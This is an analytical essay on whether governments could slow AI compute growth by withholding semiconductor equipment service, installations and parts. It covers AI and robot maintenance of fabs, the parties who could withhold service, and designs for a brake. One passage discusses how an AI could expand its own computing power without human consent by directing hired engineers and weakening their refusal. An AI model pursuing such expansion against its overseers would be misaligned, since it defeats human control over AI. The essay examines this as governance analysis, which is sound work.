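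If owners retired chips after three years, the worst row would end at 88, lower than it began. That extreme case is unlikely. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity, and if new chips became scarce, they would run the old ones until they broke.

### More from the same chips

AI developers can also get more out of the chips they have. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of computing power had grown about 1.8-fold. If all of that gain came from software and continued at the same rate, a fixed stock of chips would do about 5.5 times as much of this work after three years. Some of it probably came from newer chips that suit agents better, so the gain on old chips would be smaller.

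Models also become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts that demand for computing power will soon outrun supply and that prices for the best models will rise. It also forecasts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's best ones, because training and running a model of a given ability takes less computing power each year. A brake would make such savings more valuable, and developers would put more effort into finding them.

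These gains would happen with or without a brake, so they do not close the gap between the two cases. But AI would keep improving while the brake was in place. Anyone who wants a brake in order to delay a particular capability, such as AI that can do AI research, has to ask whether better software will make it possible on the chips that already exist.

Software progress may depend on compute, because researchers test their ideas by training and running models. If a shortage of chips for experiments limits researchers, slower growth in compute would slow software progress too. It would have little effect if they instead lack good ideas, which more capable AI might supply. Much of the disagreement over whether software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion is about which of these is the limit.

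The leading developers would feel a shortage last. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 11% of the world's stock. If the stock stopped growing, OpenAI could still multiply its share several times by renting or buying chips other companies now use, provided it could outbid them.

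## Whether AI and robots could replace service engineers

An installation stop would have to last three years to set AI compute back by about nine months, and chip makers would spend those years looking for other ways to start and repair their machines. The earlier estimates of how long it would take to replace the toolmaker's service assume that people learn and do all the work. If AI can find faults and robots can fit parts, it could take less time. The third premise of the case for a brake, that nobody can replace this service in time, would then be doubtful.

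Any service job requires finding the fault, deciding on the repair, handling the parts and verifying the result. Automation has advanced much further in processing the information these jobs involve than in doing the physical work.

### Finding the fault and choosing the repair

Software already finds many of the faults that sensors can detect. Tim Archer, Lam Research's chief executive, says the company's diagnostic software, Equipment Intelligence, analyses "massive amounts of data coming from our tools on every single wafer". According to MarketBeat, he says this shortens troubleshooting and helps machines of the same type perform alike, but he didn't say how much time it saves. In April 2026 he announced that a leading maker of logic chips would use the software for critical deposition steps (AlphaStreet, *Lam Research Corporation Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

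Much maintenance needs no diagnosis, because parts wear out on a known schedule. 손 (2026), in *"가끔 내가 '무인 편의점 알바인가' 해요" 반도체 장비 '파수꾼' 비정규직 PM*, interviewed two contract workers who maintain equipment in Samsung's fabs in South Korea. One, under the pseudonym Lee Jung-hee, looks after machines that polish wafers flat. Lee starts each shift with a spreadsheet that needs only a simple rule, not AI, to mark a part in red when its time is nearly up, for example after 48 hours if the part lasts 50.

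Mobile robots can look for faults where there are few sensors. The American contract chip maker GlobalFoundries has used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, at its Vermont fab for more than four years. Spot walks among pumps, motors and gas equipment, reading gauges and measuring temperatures. Since April, two more have patrolled the floor below the clean room in Singapore. These two have covered about 900 kilometres and made over 90,000 inspections, or roughly 200 a day each, and 99% of their missions have succeeded, according to *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입* (최란, 2026). But the robots inspect the fab's supporting systems, and reading a gauge is much easier than inspecting the inside of a scanner or feeling a slight warp in a cooling hose, as one engineer did.

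In routine cases, the right repair is usually obvious once the fault is known. Samsung's own engineers sit outside the clean room, watch the machines on computers and send Lee an order when something needs replacing. They get all their information about the machines on a screen and send their decisions by phone or message, so AI could do this part of the job without a robot.

Diagnosing rare faults is harder to automate. An AI system can read every manual and error log available to it and list possible causes faster than a person. But it still has to recommend which part of the machine to open first, and a wrong guess may waste a day.

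### Fitting the parts

Handling parts is the least automated step, although robots have begun to do it. In December 2024, Lam introduced Dextro, a mobile maintenance robot with an arm and interchangeable "hands" that a technician or engineer operates in the fab (Plant Services, *Maintenance Mindset*). Its tasks include cleaning the chambers of etching machines and replacing worn parts (Price, 2024, *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*). Without it, a team of technicians would have to reach into the machine.

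Lam says its Dextro robot installs consumable parts more than twice as accurately as people do. Notebookcheck reported at the launch that the robot was servicing 50 to 100 chambers that needed monthly maintenance, or two or three jobs a day. Lam has more than 100,000 chambers in customers' fabs, so a hundred robots servicing 100 chambers each would cover about a tenth of them.

By April 2026 Dextro could service eight types of Lam machine, up from six a quarter earlier, and Lam was about to ship the first Dextro for a deposition machine. On the next earnings call, according to the transcript *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, Archer said that the number of maintenance tasks Dextro could automate had doubled since the start of the year, and that the rollout was still in its "very early stages". He also claimed higher availability and more repairs that succeed the first time, but gave no figures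 for either.

When Lam launched Dextro, a Samsung executive called its maintenance "error-free", according to The Robot Report. Since no maintenance stays error-free for long, the remark is an endorsement rather than an error rate. Lam's service contracts are better evidence. In October, Archer said that the robots and diagnostic software had helped Lam win performance-based service contracts with several memory makers (*Lam Research Corporation Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). If these contracts tie Lam's pay to how well the machines run, as the name suggests, Lam loses money when its robots perform poorly.

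Chip makers have also started their own programmes. Samsung has set up a robotics team for its fabs, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects it to target preventive maintenance first. According to 이호길 (2026), in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, the team plans to choose outside partners this year, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots to work from 2028. GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, in early 2027. The tests will first aim to find out which fab jobs a humanoid could do.

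| Programme | Tasks | Reported performance | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dextro (Lam) | Cleaning chambers and replacing worn parts, with a human operator | More than twice the accuracy of manual installation (Lam's claim) | Eight types of Lam machine by April 2026 |
| Equipment Intelligence (Lam) | Finding faults and matching machines | Shorter troubleshooting, no figure (Lam's claim) | Customers in memory and logic |
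| Spot (GlobalFoundries) | Reading gauges, measuring temperatures | 99% of missions successful (the companies' figure) | Two in Singapore, others in Vermont; more sites planned |
| Atlas (GlobalFoundries) | Still to be chosen | None yet | Tests from early 2027 |
| Samsung's robotics team | Probably preventive maintenance first | None yet | Planned from 2028 |

Lee's work shows why automation may spread slowly from one task to the next. The polishing pads stick so firmly that Lee has to tear them off by hand, and a pad soaked in chemicals sometimes comes loose all at once and hits Lee in the face. The job is easy to describe, but the force needed changes each time. A robot or a redesigned pad could probably handle it eventually, but the next such job would need its own solution.

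### Checking the result

Machines do most of the measuring after a repair. The fab runs test wafers, inspection machines check for defects and misaligned layers, and software compares the results with the specification. An equipment engineer then decides whether the repaired machine can return to production. AI could take over much of that judgement, and the quick, numerical feedback from these tests would also help it learn which repairs work.

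A robot needs to check its own work during the repair as well. Suppose a repair has 50 steps, and a robot gets each of them right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, it completes the whole job correctly in

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

of cases. At 99.9% per step the figure is 95%. A patrolling robot that fails one mission in a hundred can just go round again, but one that drops a bolt into a vacuum chamber has made the fault worse. People also make mistakes at this rate or higher, but they usually notice a badly seated part and start again. How often a robot notices its own errors may therefore matter more than how often it makes them.

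Tests run on the day of the work miss some mistakes. A slightly loose connection may hold for three weeks, so short trials will tend to make both robots and new staff look more reliable than they are.

### AI guiding the people already in the fab

A chip maker does not have to wait for robots to replace service engineers if AI can tell the company's own staff what to do. AI could fill the role of the remote expert in ASML's headset tests. The person at the machine would still have to be careful and reasonably skilled, but would no longer need years of experience with that model of machine.

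Most of the benefit would come from repairing hard faults faster. In the earlier illustration, five repairs in 100 took 500 hours each because nobody on site understood the fault, and uptime was about 85%. If AI guidance cut those five repairs to 100 hours each, the mean repair time would fall from 34.5 to 14.5 hours, and uptime would rise to 93%. But if two of the five were waiting for a part that nobody could supply, those two would still take 500 hours each, the mean would be 22.5 hours, and uptime would reach only 90%.

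AI guidance could shorten substitution times considerably. ASML takes close to a year to train an engineer to work alone, mostly to teach them to recognise problems and know the procedures. A chip maker whose equipment engineers have worked beside ASML's for years already has the manual skill and some of the knowledge. With good AI guidance, the estimate of one to three years for most EUV repairs might fall to between six and eighteen months. That range is a guess, and it assumes parts in stock and a usable set of manuals. A new fab with new staff would gain less.

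Samsung's contract workers in South Korea are a useful test of this idea, because Samsung already separates the person who decides from the person who does the work. Samsung's own employees did this maintenance until around 2000. Now contractors do it on instruction, up to 15 machines a day in Lee's case. The arrangement works well enough for Samsung to keep it, but it has drawbacks that AI guidance might share. The second worker, under the pseudonym Choi Tae-il, maintains the system that carries wafers around the fab at Cheonan. He says a quarter of his employer's maintenance staff left last year, and that those who stay repeat basic tasks and learn little else. A fab that relied on guided beginners might struggle to train new experts, though it might need few of them if the AI's guidance were good enough.

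### What the AI would be missing

An AI system working for a chip maker cut off from a toolmaker's support would start without the toolmaker's service records. Farah (2020), writing for Applied Materials, explains that the company derives its best methods partly from sensor data, and by 2020 it maintained many thousands of machines under service agreements. The chip maker would have only its own logs and what its engineers remember.

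AI may partly make up for a chip maker's lack of the toolmaker's knowledge. It can use the chip maker's records more thoroughly than people do, including years of shift reports that nobody has had time to reread. It could also help get data out of the machine's own computers. That might take a human team a year or two, but AI is especially good at reading unfamiliar software and could cut the time to weeks or months. Rare hardware faults would remain difficult, because the drawings that explain them belong to the toolmaker and its suppliers.

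Practice is harder to get. Robots usually learn physical tasks by repeating them, and they could practice far more often on some machines than on others. If each of Lam's 100,000 chambers needed maintenance once a month, that would be 1.2 million jobs a year. The world's EUV scanners need about 2,900 new collector mirrors a year, and a single chip maker changes only a fraction of those. A robot could therefore learn to service etching machines long before it learned to service scanners, but etching is where chip makers depend least on any one toolmaker.

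Practising on a scarce machine is also expensive. At ASML's low estimate of €120,000 for an hour's stop, 100 practice changes of a collector mirror, at eight hours each, would cost €96 million. Chip makers short of capacity already hesitate to stop machines. Doug Bettinger, Lam's finance chief, told investors in October that customers can struggle to find time to take machines offline for upgrades. If toolmakers withdrew service, however, a fab could train people and robots on scanners that had stopped working for lack of parts.

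Better advice from AI can't replace missing parts. Bettinger said in October that spare parts are the largest component of Lam's customer-support business. AI might help copy valves and circuit boards from samples, and in time it might help someone learn to polish EUV mirrors, but they would still need a factory, special measuring instruments and many failed mirrors.

The robot may also belong to the toolmaker. Lam, for example, offers Dextro as part of its service for its own machines. If Lam withdrew from a customer, it would presumably withdraw the robot's software and support too, and a fab that had let its own technicians go would be worse off than before. Toolmakers' robots can therefore increase a chip maker's dependence even while reducing the number of engineers. A robot that Samsung develops with partners it chooses is a better route to independence, provided it can work on machines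 without their makers' cooperation.

### Human hands and human control

Lee's job suggests that AI might be able to expand its own computing power without human consent even while the machines need human hands, though people sometimes argue otherwise. Lee does work that no robot in the fab does, yet has no say in what gets done and doesn't know what all the chemicals are. Samsung needs Lee or someone else to do this work, but Samsung still controls it.

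A company could run its maintenance largely on AI and pay willing engineers to do the physical work, possibly including people who used to work for the toolmaker. The company would not have to deceive or coerce them, since they would be doing an ordinary job for a wage. The need for human engineers would restrain the company only if enough of the people who could do the work refused, or if someone with authority over them forbade it.

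AI guidance makes refusal less effective because it lets more people do the work. If only 200 engineers in a country can repair a scanner, the refusal of 100 is a serious problem for the fabs, but it hardly matters if 20,000 technicians can do the repair with guidance. A service brake depends on the toolmaker's control over parts, software and staff, and AI weakens the control over staff first.

### The case that the dependence fades within a few years

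In one scenario, AI guidance lets chip makers' staff do most repairs by 2028, and Samsung's first robots arrive in its fabs that year. Robots take over more of the routine work each year. Lam doubled Dextro's tasks in about half a year, which suggests they might. Engineers who used to work for toolmakers help train both people and machines, and chip makers, having seen what happened in China, stock parts for the remaining work. By 2030, a toolmaker that withdrew its engineers would inconvenience its largest customers but would not stop them from growing.

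The best argument for this view is that any AI capable enough to make a government want a brake could probably also help to maintain the fabs. The government would be worried that AI could drive its own expansion, and AI that good at research and engineering would probably also be good at diagnosing a scanner, writing repair procedures and controlling a robot. The brake could therefore work only in the period after AI progress had become alarming and before AI could do this maintenance work, and that period might be short.

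AI may automate physical work years after it automates research, and Forethought expects it to automate chip production last. An AI that can improve its own training methods may still be unable to hold a collector mirror steady. Such a lag would make a brake useful for longer, but only if people guided by AI also took years to become able to do the work, and it is much harder to see why they would.

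### The case that it lasts

The case against replacement starts with installation, which a brake would probably stop. Robots do well on small jobs that recur every month, but installing an EUV machine takes a large crew and differs from fab to fab. Each chip maker will also do relatively few installations, since it will receive only a share of the 85 or so standard EUV machines planned for 2027. AI could guide a chip maker's own crew, but the crew would also need ASML's alignment instruments and software.

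So far the toolmakers that automate are also hiring. Lam added about 1,900 employees in the September quarter, mainly because it needed more factory and field staff to make and install machines. It ended the quarter with around 24,300 employees, 18% more than in March, while quarterly revenue had risen 41%. Robots may partly explain why revenue grew faster than staff, but higher prices and a different product mix would have the same effect. Lam expects ten major new fabs to start operating during 2027, and Bettinger named hiring and training among the things that have to go right.

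Past automation in fabs also shifted work more than it eliminated it. At Cheonan, robots on ceiling rails now carry wafers between machines, which people used to do by hand. Choi's two-person team maintains more than 100 of these robots, along with over 60 storage units and more than 20 lifts and conveyors. Some lines have ten errors a day and others 100, and Choi thinks the company needs 50% more people. Maintenance robots will need maintenance too, although firms other than toolmakers could provide it.

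The need for spare parts is the strongest argument that AI and robots would not end the dependence on toolmakers. Even a perfect robot with a perfect diagnosis would need a replacement mirror to install. An EUV fleet cut off from its toolmaker would use up its reserves of parts within a few years at most, however well AI could repair it.

Chip makers' dependence on toolmakers' engineers seems likely to fade well before their dependence on toolmakers' parts. AI and robots could replace the engineers for etching and deposition machines by around 2030. By then, a chip maker with experienced staff might manage most repairs to EUV machines without ASML's engineers, but it probably couldn't install many new machines, and it couldn't keep up the repairs for long without new optics. A government that planned to slow AI compute by controlling service engineers alone would be relying on the part of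 the toolmakers' service that AI is most likely to replace, so it would have more time if it also controlled parts.

### What would tell the two cases apart

Several things that may happen in the next two or three years would shift these estimates:

- Samsung will evaluate robots in 2027. If they can open a vacuum chamber, replace a part and return the machine to specification without an operator, robots are moving faster than the lasting case allows. If they end up wiping surfaces and carrying parts, it gains support.
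- Toolmakers could begin to need fewer field engineers for each machine in use while uptime holds steady. Total headcount says little during a boom, when new installations hide any saving.
- A chip maker might install or repair an EUV module with its own crew and AI guidance. The number of hours it took, compared with ASML's usual time, would be more informative than any demonstration on a training machine.
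- Somebody other than Zeiss might clean, recoat or make an EUV collector mirror that lasts. This would weaken the parts side of the argument, which no progress in robotics can do alone.

A chip maker could test AI guidance cheaply by the industry's standards. It could pick two similar scanners and, on one of them, replace ASML's second-line support with an AI system that its own engineers consult for three months. At €120,000 an hour, even 100 extra hours of downtime would cost €12 million, a small price for learning how long the fab could manage without that support. ASML would have reason to object to the trial, and the chip maker to keep the result private.

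China may provide the larger test. If the MATCH Act passes and ASML has to leave the advanced fabs there, engineers advised by AI will try to keep more than 300 immersion scanners running with few new parts. As stocks of spare parts run low in the second and third years, it would become clear whether better diagnosis can make up for parts the fabs can't buy.

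## Who would withhold service, and at what cost

Even if fabs could not replace their toolmakers' service for years, using that dependence to slow AI compute would require someone willing to withhold service early enough to matter. This fourth premise looks like the weakest, because the five parties that could stop service at a leading fab all have strong reasons not to.

| Who | What they could stop | How fast | Main reason to refuse |
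|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's managers | Staff, parts, software and advice | Days | They would lose most of their sales |
| The Dutch government | Exports of machines, parts and technical information | Weeks | It would harm its most valuable technology company and its allies |
| The US government | American toolmakers' service; foreign toolmakers' through their American content | Days for American companies, longer for others | Its own AI companies and fabs would lose most |
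| The government where the fab stands | Visas, building permits, the fab itself | Days | Its economy depends on the fab |
| The engineers | Their own work | The same day | They would lose their pay, and others might replace them |

### What each party would lose

ASML's managers have the most complete power to withhold service, because they control the people, parts, software and advice. They can also move quickly, as they did when ASML's engineers left Fujian Jinhua in 2018, but Jinhua was one small customer. AI-driven demand helped raise ASML's net profit to €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). New machines brought in about €8.4 billion of that quarter's €11.7 billion in sales, or 72%. Analysts at Bank of America estimate that a complete ban on selling and servicing in China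 would cost ASML 14–15% of its revenue (Huxiu 2026, *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板*). Stopping installations everywhere would therefore put about five times as much revenue at risk as the China ban, which ASML is already fighting.

Governments could probably pay ASML enough to agree to withhold service. At its third-quarter pace, ASML earns about €20 billion a year, or 2–3% of what companies now spend on AI each year. Chip makers and AI developers would lose far more than ASML, and no government could easily compensate them.

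The other toolmakers have less power to act alone. If Lam refused to service etching machines, its customers would turn to Tokyo Electron. An agreement among toolmakers to refuse service would probably break competition law unless governments ordered it.

The Dutch government already licenses exports of EUV machines, so it could presumably refuse licences for Taiwan as it does for China. It has less control over service, because no Dutch rule binds engineers abroad, and many of ASML's people and spare parts are already near the fabs. To stop service, it would have to order or persuade ASML itself.

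The Dutch government's dispute with Washington over the MATCH Act gives some idea of how it would respond. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". If the bill becomes law, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited by the Chinese state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). This dispute is over a fifth of ASML's sales, and the government would fight harder over the rest. But it objects mainly to Washington deciding for it, and might accept a measure it had helped design.

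Japan has similar leverage through Tokyo Electron's coating and developing machines. An EUV scanner is useless without one, so Japan could block a new EUV line even if the Dutch government did nothing.

The United States could act fastest. It can order Applied Materials, Lam and KLA to leave a fab at once, and its rules on foreign goods could also cover ASML's machines. But it is also home to the companies that design and buy most AI chips. Last year Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a measure on chip exports from the defence bill, though that measure was much milder than a brake on the whole supply of AI chips. In a Senate hearing in December, Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the measure, according to Faisal.

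The policy researcher Dean Ball goes further in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calling it "senseless" to try to deny compute to the domestic economy. Ball wants rules that make AI safer while its use spreads, and the remark is fair for that purpose, but it does not address the view that the growth of compute is itself the danger.

The government of the fab's own country could refuse visas to visiting engineers, but it could just as well order the fab to stop. That government is more likely to undermine a service cutoff that others impose. For example, Taiwan could encourage TSMC to hire ASML's local engineers and ban the removal of spare parts already on the island.

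Engineers can stop work without anyone's permission. Installing an EUV machine takes a large crew, and a few alignment specialists could hold up the rest by refusing to work. But ASML's engineers work in many countries, so a walkout in Arizona would not stop an installation in Taiwan. Most strikes are about pay and end when the employer offers more. To slow the growth of AI compute, a refusal on grounds of conscience would have to last for years and spread to most of the people who can do the job, even as AI guidance made it easier to train replacements. Such a refusal would probably delay some machines by weeks.

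### Why China is a poor guide

The withdrawals from Chinese fabs show that toolmakers stop service within days when a government orders it. The United States was trying to hold back a rival, so it intended the damage to those fabs. Stopping service worldwide would do the same damage to TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel, which are ASML's largest customers and supply US allies.

Governments have found it hard to agree even on measures against a rival, as the dispute over the MATCH Act shows. Reiners (2026) notes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the White House will still have discretion over how strictly to apply the bill if it passes, and that European governments do not share Washington's interest in weakening China's AI industry. According to Huxiu, Dutch ministers have complained that the United States restricts its allies while itself still exporting powerful AI chips to China.

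As far as anyone has shown, all the world's working EUV machines are outside China. Withdrawing only EUV service would therefore slow the United States and its allies but not Chinese fabs, which print with DUV scanners. An American president who took the danger seriously might still reject this brake for that reason.

China would also have to accept a limit, presumably on the 343 immersion scanners it already has. Peter Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Those treaties took years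 to negotiate, and nobody has begun negotiating one on chip-making machines.

### A build-out in 2028

Suppose it is January 2028. AI systems do most of the research at several American companies, and the profits pay for new fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and Arizona. AI also designs the production lines and schedules the contractors. ASML ships 110 standard EUV machines a year. If each takes five months to install, engineers are installing about 45 at any time.

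ASML's order book provides the earliest evidence because it shows the expansion years ahead. But orders look the same whether a fab serves an AI running out of control or a profitable industry. If governments had stopped installations whenever orders surged, they would have stopped them in 2026.

AI companies have better evidence, because they know how much of their research AI does and how fast their models improve. Governments would see it only if the companies shared it. Barnett recommends mandatory reports on AI capabilities, outside audits and perhaps resident inspectors, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at American reactors. Without such measures, the Dutch government could stop the machines but would know little about the reasons to do so. The US government would know more, but it would also lose the most if the machines stopped.

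The third kind of evidence is an accident. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says that an emergency may unfortunately be necessary before governments worry enough to consider a halt. An accident would persuade people, but stopping installation takes more than a year to affect the supply of chips. Governments would therefore sensibly begin by switching off the data centres involved, which works the same day.

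Taiwan and South Korea would each have a further reason to wait. If Taiwan stopped installations alone, TSMC's customers would go to Samsung, and if South Korea did, Samsung's customers would go to TSMC. Most likely, nobody would act until something went wrong, and the United States would then ask the Netherlands and Japan to stop installations, too late to affect that year's chips.

Acting early would mean accepting the cost of false alarms. Suppose governments stop installations for six months, find they were mistaken and let ASML resume at the old rate. The fleet is then 55 machines smaller than planned. If AI has by then taken all the advanced wafers it can get, the mistake would hold up about $770 billion of data centres a year (55 times $14 billion) until ASML caught up. That figure measures spending, not lost profit, but finance ministers would still take it seriously.

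### Three designs for a brake

Governments could design a brake in at least three ways. In an emergency withdrawal, toolmakers would withdraw all staff, parts, software and remote help when ordered to. Under a cap, they could install only an agreed number of machines a year. Under a standing licence, they would need a permit before starting up each new machine, and officials would normally grant it.

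| | Emergency withdrawal | Cap on installations | Licence for each installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Total chip output falls over weeks or months | Affects chip supply more than a year after installations slow | The same as a cap, but officials can stop at any time without new negotiations |
| Ordinary chips | Production falls for phones, cars and hospitals | Present output continues, but AI buyers outbid others for it | The same as a cap, unless permits limit what the fab may make |
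| Checking | Hard, because thousands of people could go on helping | Easy for machines, harder for upgrades | Easy for machines, harder for conditions on products |
| Risk of misuse | One order could cripple any fab | Officials have little discretion once they have agreed on the number | Officials could favour or punish a company with every application |

An emergency withdrawal of service would work fastest and do the most damage. Each ten-percentage-point drop in uptime across 350 EUV machines would cost chip makers about €100 million a day, or €37 billion a year, at ASML's low estimate for a stopped machine. Downtime on other tools would add to these losses.

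Withdrawing service might also fail to limit AI compute. AI used about 12 of every 100 advanced logic wafers in 2025. If a withdrawal cut output from 100 to 50, AI companies could still double their use to 24 if they paid more than other buyers, leaving 26 for everyone else. Phone makers would suffer before AI developers did. Governments could prevent this by rationing wafers or by also withdrawing service from packaging machines, since AI already uses most packaging capacity. AI's share of wafers may be much larger by 2028, and a withdrawal would then affect AI more.

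A cap has the same fault but takes effect more slowly. As AI took a larger share of a fixed supply of wafers, makers of ordinary electronics would get fewer, and much of the harm from a measure aimed at AI would fall on them.

A cap would be easy to check by the standards of arms control. ASML is the only seller, and its EUV machines are too big to install unnoticed. Inspectors could compare ASML's records with the chip makers' and visit the fabs. Upgrades are harder to police. The NXE:3800E's recent gain in speed, repeated across 350 machines, would add as much capacity as about 16 extra machines, a quarter of ASML's output this year. A sensible cap would therefore limit the total number of wafers the machines can process, as well as the number of machines.

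Someone also has to set the number of installations. Ball mentions a "Compute Reserve", a body that would adjust the supply of compute as a central bank adjusts the supply of money. Such a body might resist pressure better than a ministry. But a central bank can change interest rates in a day, while a change in the number of installations would take more than a year to reach data centres. The reserve would therefore have to forecast how dangerous AI was going to be, which no one can do well.

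A licence requirement would impose little burden while officials approve every application, and it would give governments a record of each new machine. Governments could later start refusing applications without passing a law. Licences could also limit the share of a fab's wafers that go into AI chips. The limit would have to cover the whole fab, because otherwise the chip maker would use the new machine for phone chips and move an old one to AI chips. Inspectors would then need to know what the fab makes, which is among the things chip makers most want to hide.

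### Misuse of the power

An emergency power would be the most tempting to abuse. A government that could cripple a fab over AI could also threaten to do so in a dispute over tariffs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, raises a similar objection to remote switches in AI chips, which would give a single holder leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Ansari notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot shut down a member's nuclear facilities remotely. Withdrawing engineers would work more slowly than a remote switch, but the fab's government would object for the same reason.

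Licensing makes subtler abuse possible. During a trade dispute with South Korea, an American official could delay Samsung's applications while approving Intel's, and call the delay a safety review. Ball also shows that the scope of such powers can grow quickly. American export controls began as limits on a narrow range of products for China, and within about two years officials were regulating the spread of large data centres around the world.

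Companies might misuse the system too. Under a strict cap, the machines TSMC already owned would become more valuable, so TSMC might come to favor a rule that kept newcomers out. Ansari warns that leading AI companies could capture a central authority over compute and use it to shut out competitors and academic researchers.

Governments could reduce these risks by sharing the decision. For example, the Netherlands, Japan, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could each have one vote, and ASML could install a machine unless three of them objected. No government could then block a competitor's fab alone. The rule would also make the brake harder to apply, because the Netherlands and Japan would need a third vote from the United States, Taiwan or South Korea, which would be voting to slow its own chip industry.

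Ansari reports similar proposals for joint control of AI chips, but no detailed design. Sharing control over installations should be simpler because it needs no new hardware, and ASML's engineers would only have to wait for a permit.

The licence seems the best of the three designs if several governments control it and approval is automatic unless enough of them object, though it would still act slowly. The emergency withdrawal is fast, but because it would harm everyone else, it is hard to believe that anybody would order it except in a crisis, when a government could do more by switching off data centres.

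### Published plans to halt or limit chip production

The closest published plan to a service brake is Barnett and colleagues' Chip Production Moratorium, which would pause the making of new AI compute worldwide. They argue that this would be easier to verify than limits on how people use chips, because advanced fabs are large, expensive and fragile, and rival states could check for themselves that no new chips were coming out. Satellite images and electricity use would help show that a fab had stopped. One country might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, but they see that possibility mainly as a way to push rivals into cooperating.

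They rate each measure by how much technical work it still needs. Watching for new fabs and verifiably shutting down old ones face no technical hurdle. Restricting equipment and materials, such as EUV machines and silicon wafers, and inspecting fabs would take significant effort. They do not mention servicing. Their appendix on emergencies covers AI systems that are already running, and its last resorts include cutting off parts of the electrical grid.

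The moratorium lacks a way to stop a fab whose owner refuses to comply, and withdrawing service could provide one. If the toolmakers left, the fab would lose output without anyone attacking it. The target would be a single country breaking an agreement, and the other countries would have a common interest in stopping it. The Chinese cut-offs would therefore be a much better precedent for this than for a brake on every fab at once. Withdrawing service would also be gentler than the threats of sabotage in another plan, Hendrycks and colleagues' *Superintelligence Strategy*.

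The moratorium's promised effect is doubtful, though. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that restrictions on AI research might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. In 2026 Barnett wrote that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. The later judgement is more convincing. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, after three years a fixed stock of chips could do what once took 27 times as many.

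*The Closing Window* describes a different regime that would ban training runs above a certain size and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Chip production would continue, and inspectors would track where the new chips went. Barnett calls the concentration of the chip supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved", and recommends that governments let chip-making equipment spread only to places likely to accept inspection.

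Barnett does not discuss servicing there either, but the fabs' dependence on it supports the argument. An EUV machine still needs ASML's help after a country buys it, so selling one gives away less control than selling a machine the buyer could maintain alone. Using that control as a brake could weaken it, because chip makers would look for ways around ASML. Barnett recommends cheap steps that keep options open, not a halt. A licence that records each installation would fit these recommendations, but a worldwide withdrawal of service would not.

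Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. Governments can already monitor fabs and restrict their equipment, by this ranking, but full control of production would need more work. The ratings cover only technical and administrative readiness, and it is harder to find a government willing to restrict its own chip makers.

### Would a brake create rival suppliers?

Ball argues that each new control on compute gives adversaries more reason to build their own supply of chips. Ball thinks they will inevitably succeed, and that export controls will then stop working. ASML's chief executive makes the same argument about China, as does its finance chief, Roger Dassen, according to Stanciuc. Both executives want to keep selling there, but the argument may still be right.

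Withholding service would strengthen the incentive to replace ASML more for allied chip makers than for China. China is already spending heavily to do so, and another restriction would add little to its motives. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have had no good reason to try, but a brake would give them one, and they have money, skilled engineers and working EUV machines to learn on. They could stockpile mirrors, train their own repair crews and press Zeiss to supply them directly, all of which would take much less time than building a rival scanner.

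Supporters of a brake can reply that it only has to outlast the danger. Replacing everything ASML provides for EUV, including the optics, might take ten years or more, while a brake might need to last only three. Ball's "inevitable" is probably true over decades, but a government worried about 2029 could accept that. The effect also depends on how strictly the government uses its power. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues, in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation and lax ones allow constant evasion. By the same logic, a licence that officials almost always grant would give chip makers less reason to prepare than an emergency order that a government had already used once.

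The reply holds only for the first use of the brake. After even a short first stop, every large chip maker would hold more spare parts and employ more of its own engineers, so a second stop would do less. A government would therefore want to save the brake for the right moment. But a stop to installations works only if it starts more than a year before the danger, when the evidence is weakest and the government would be least sure that the moment had come.
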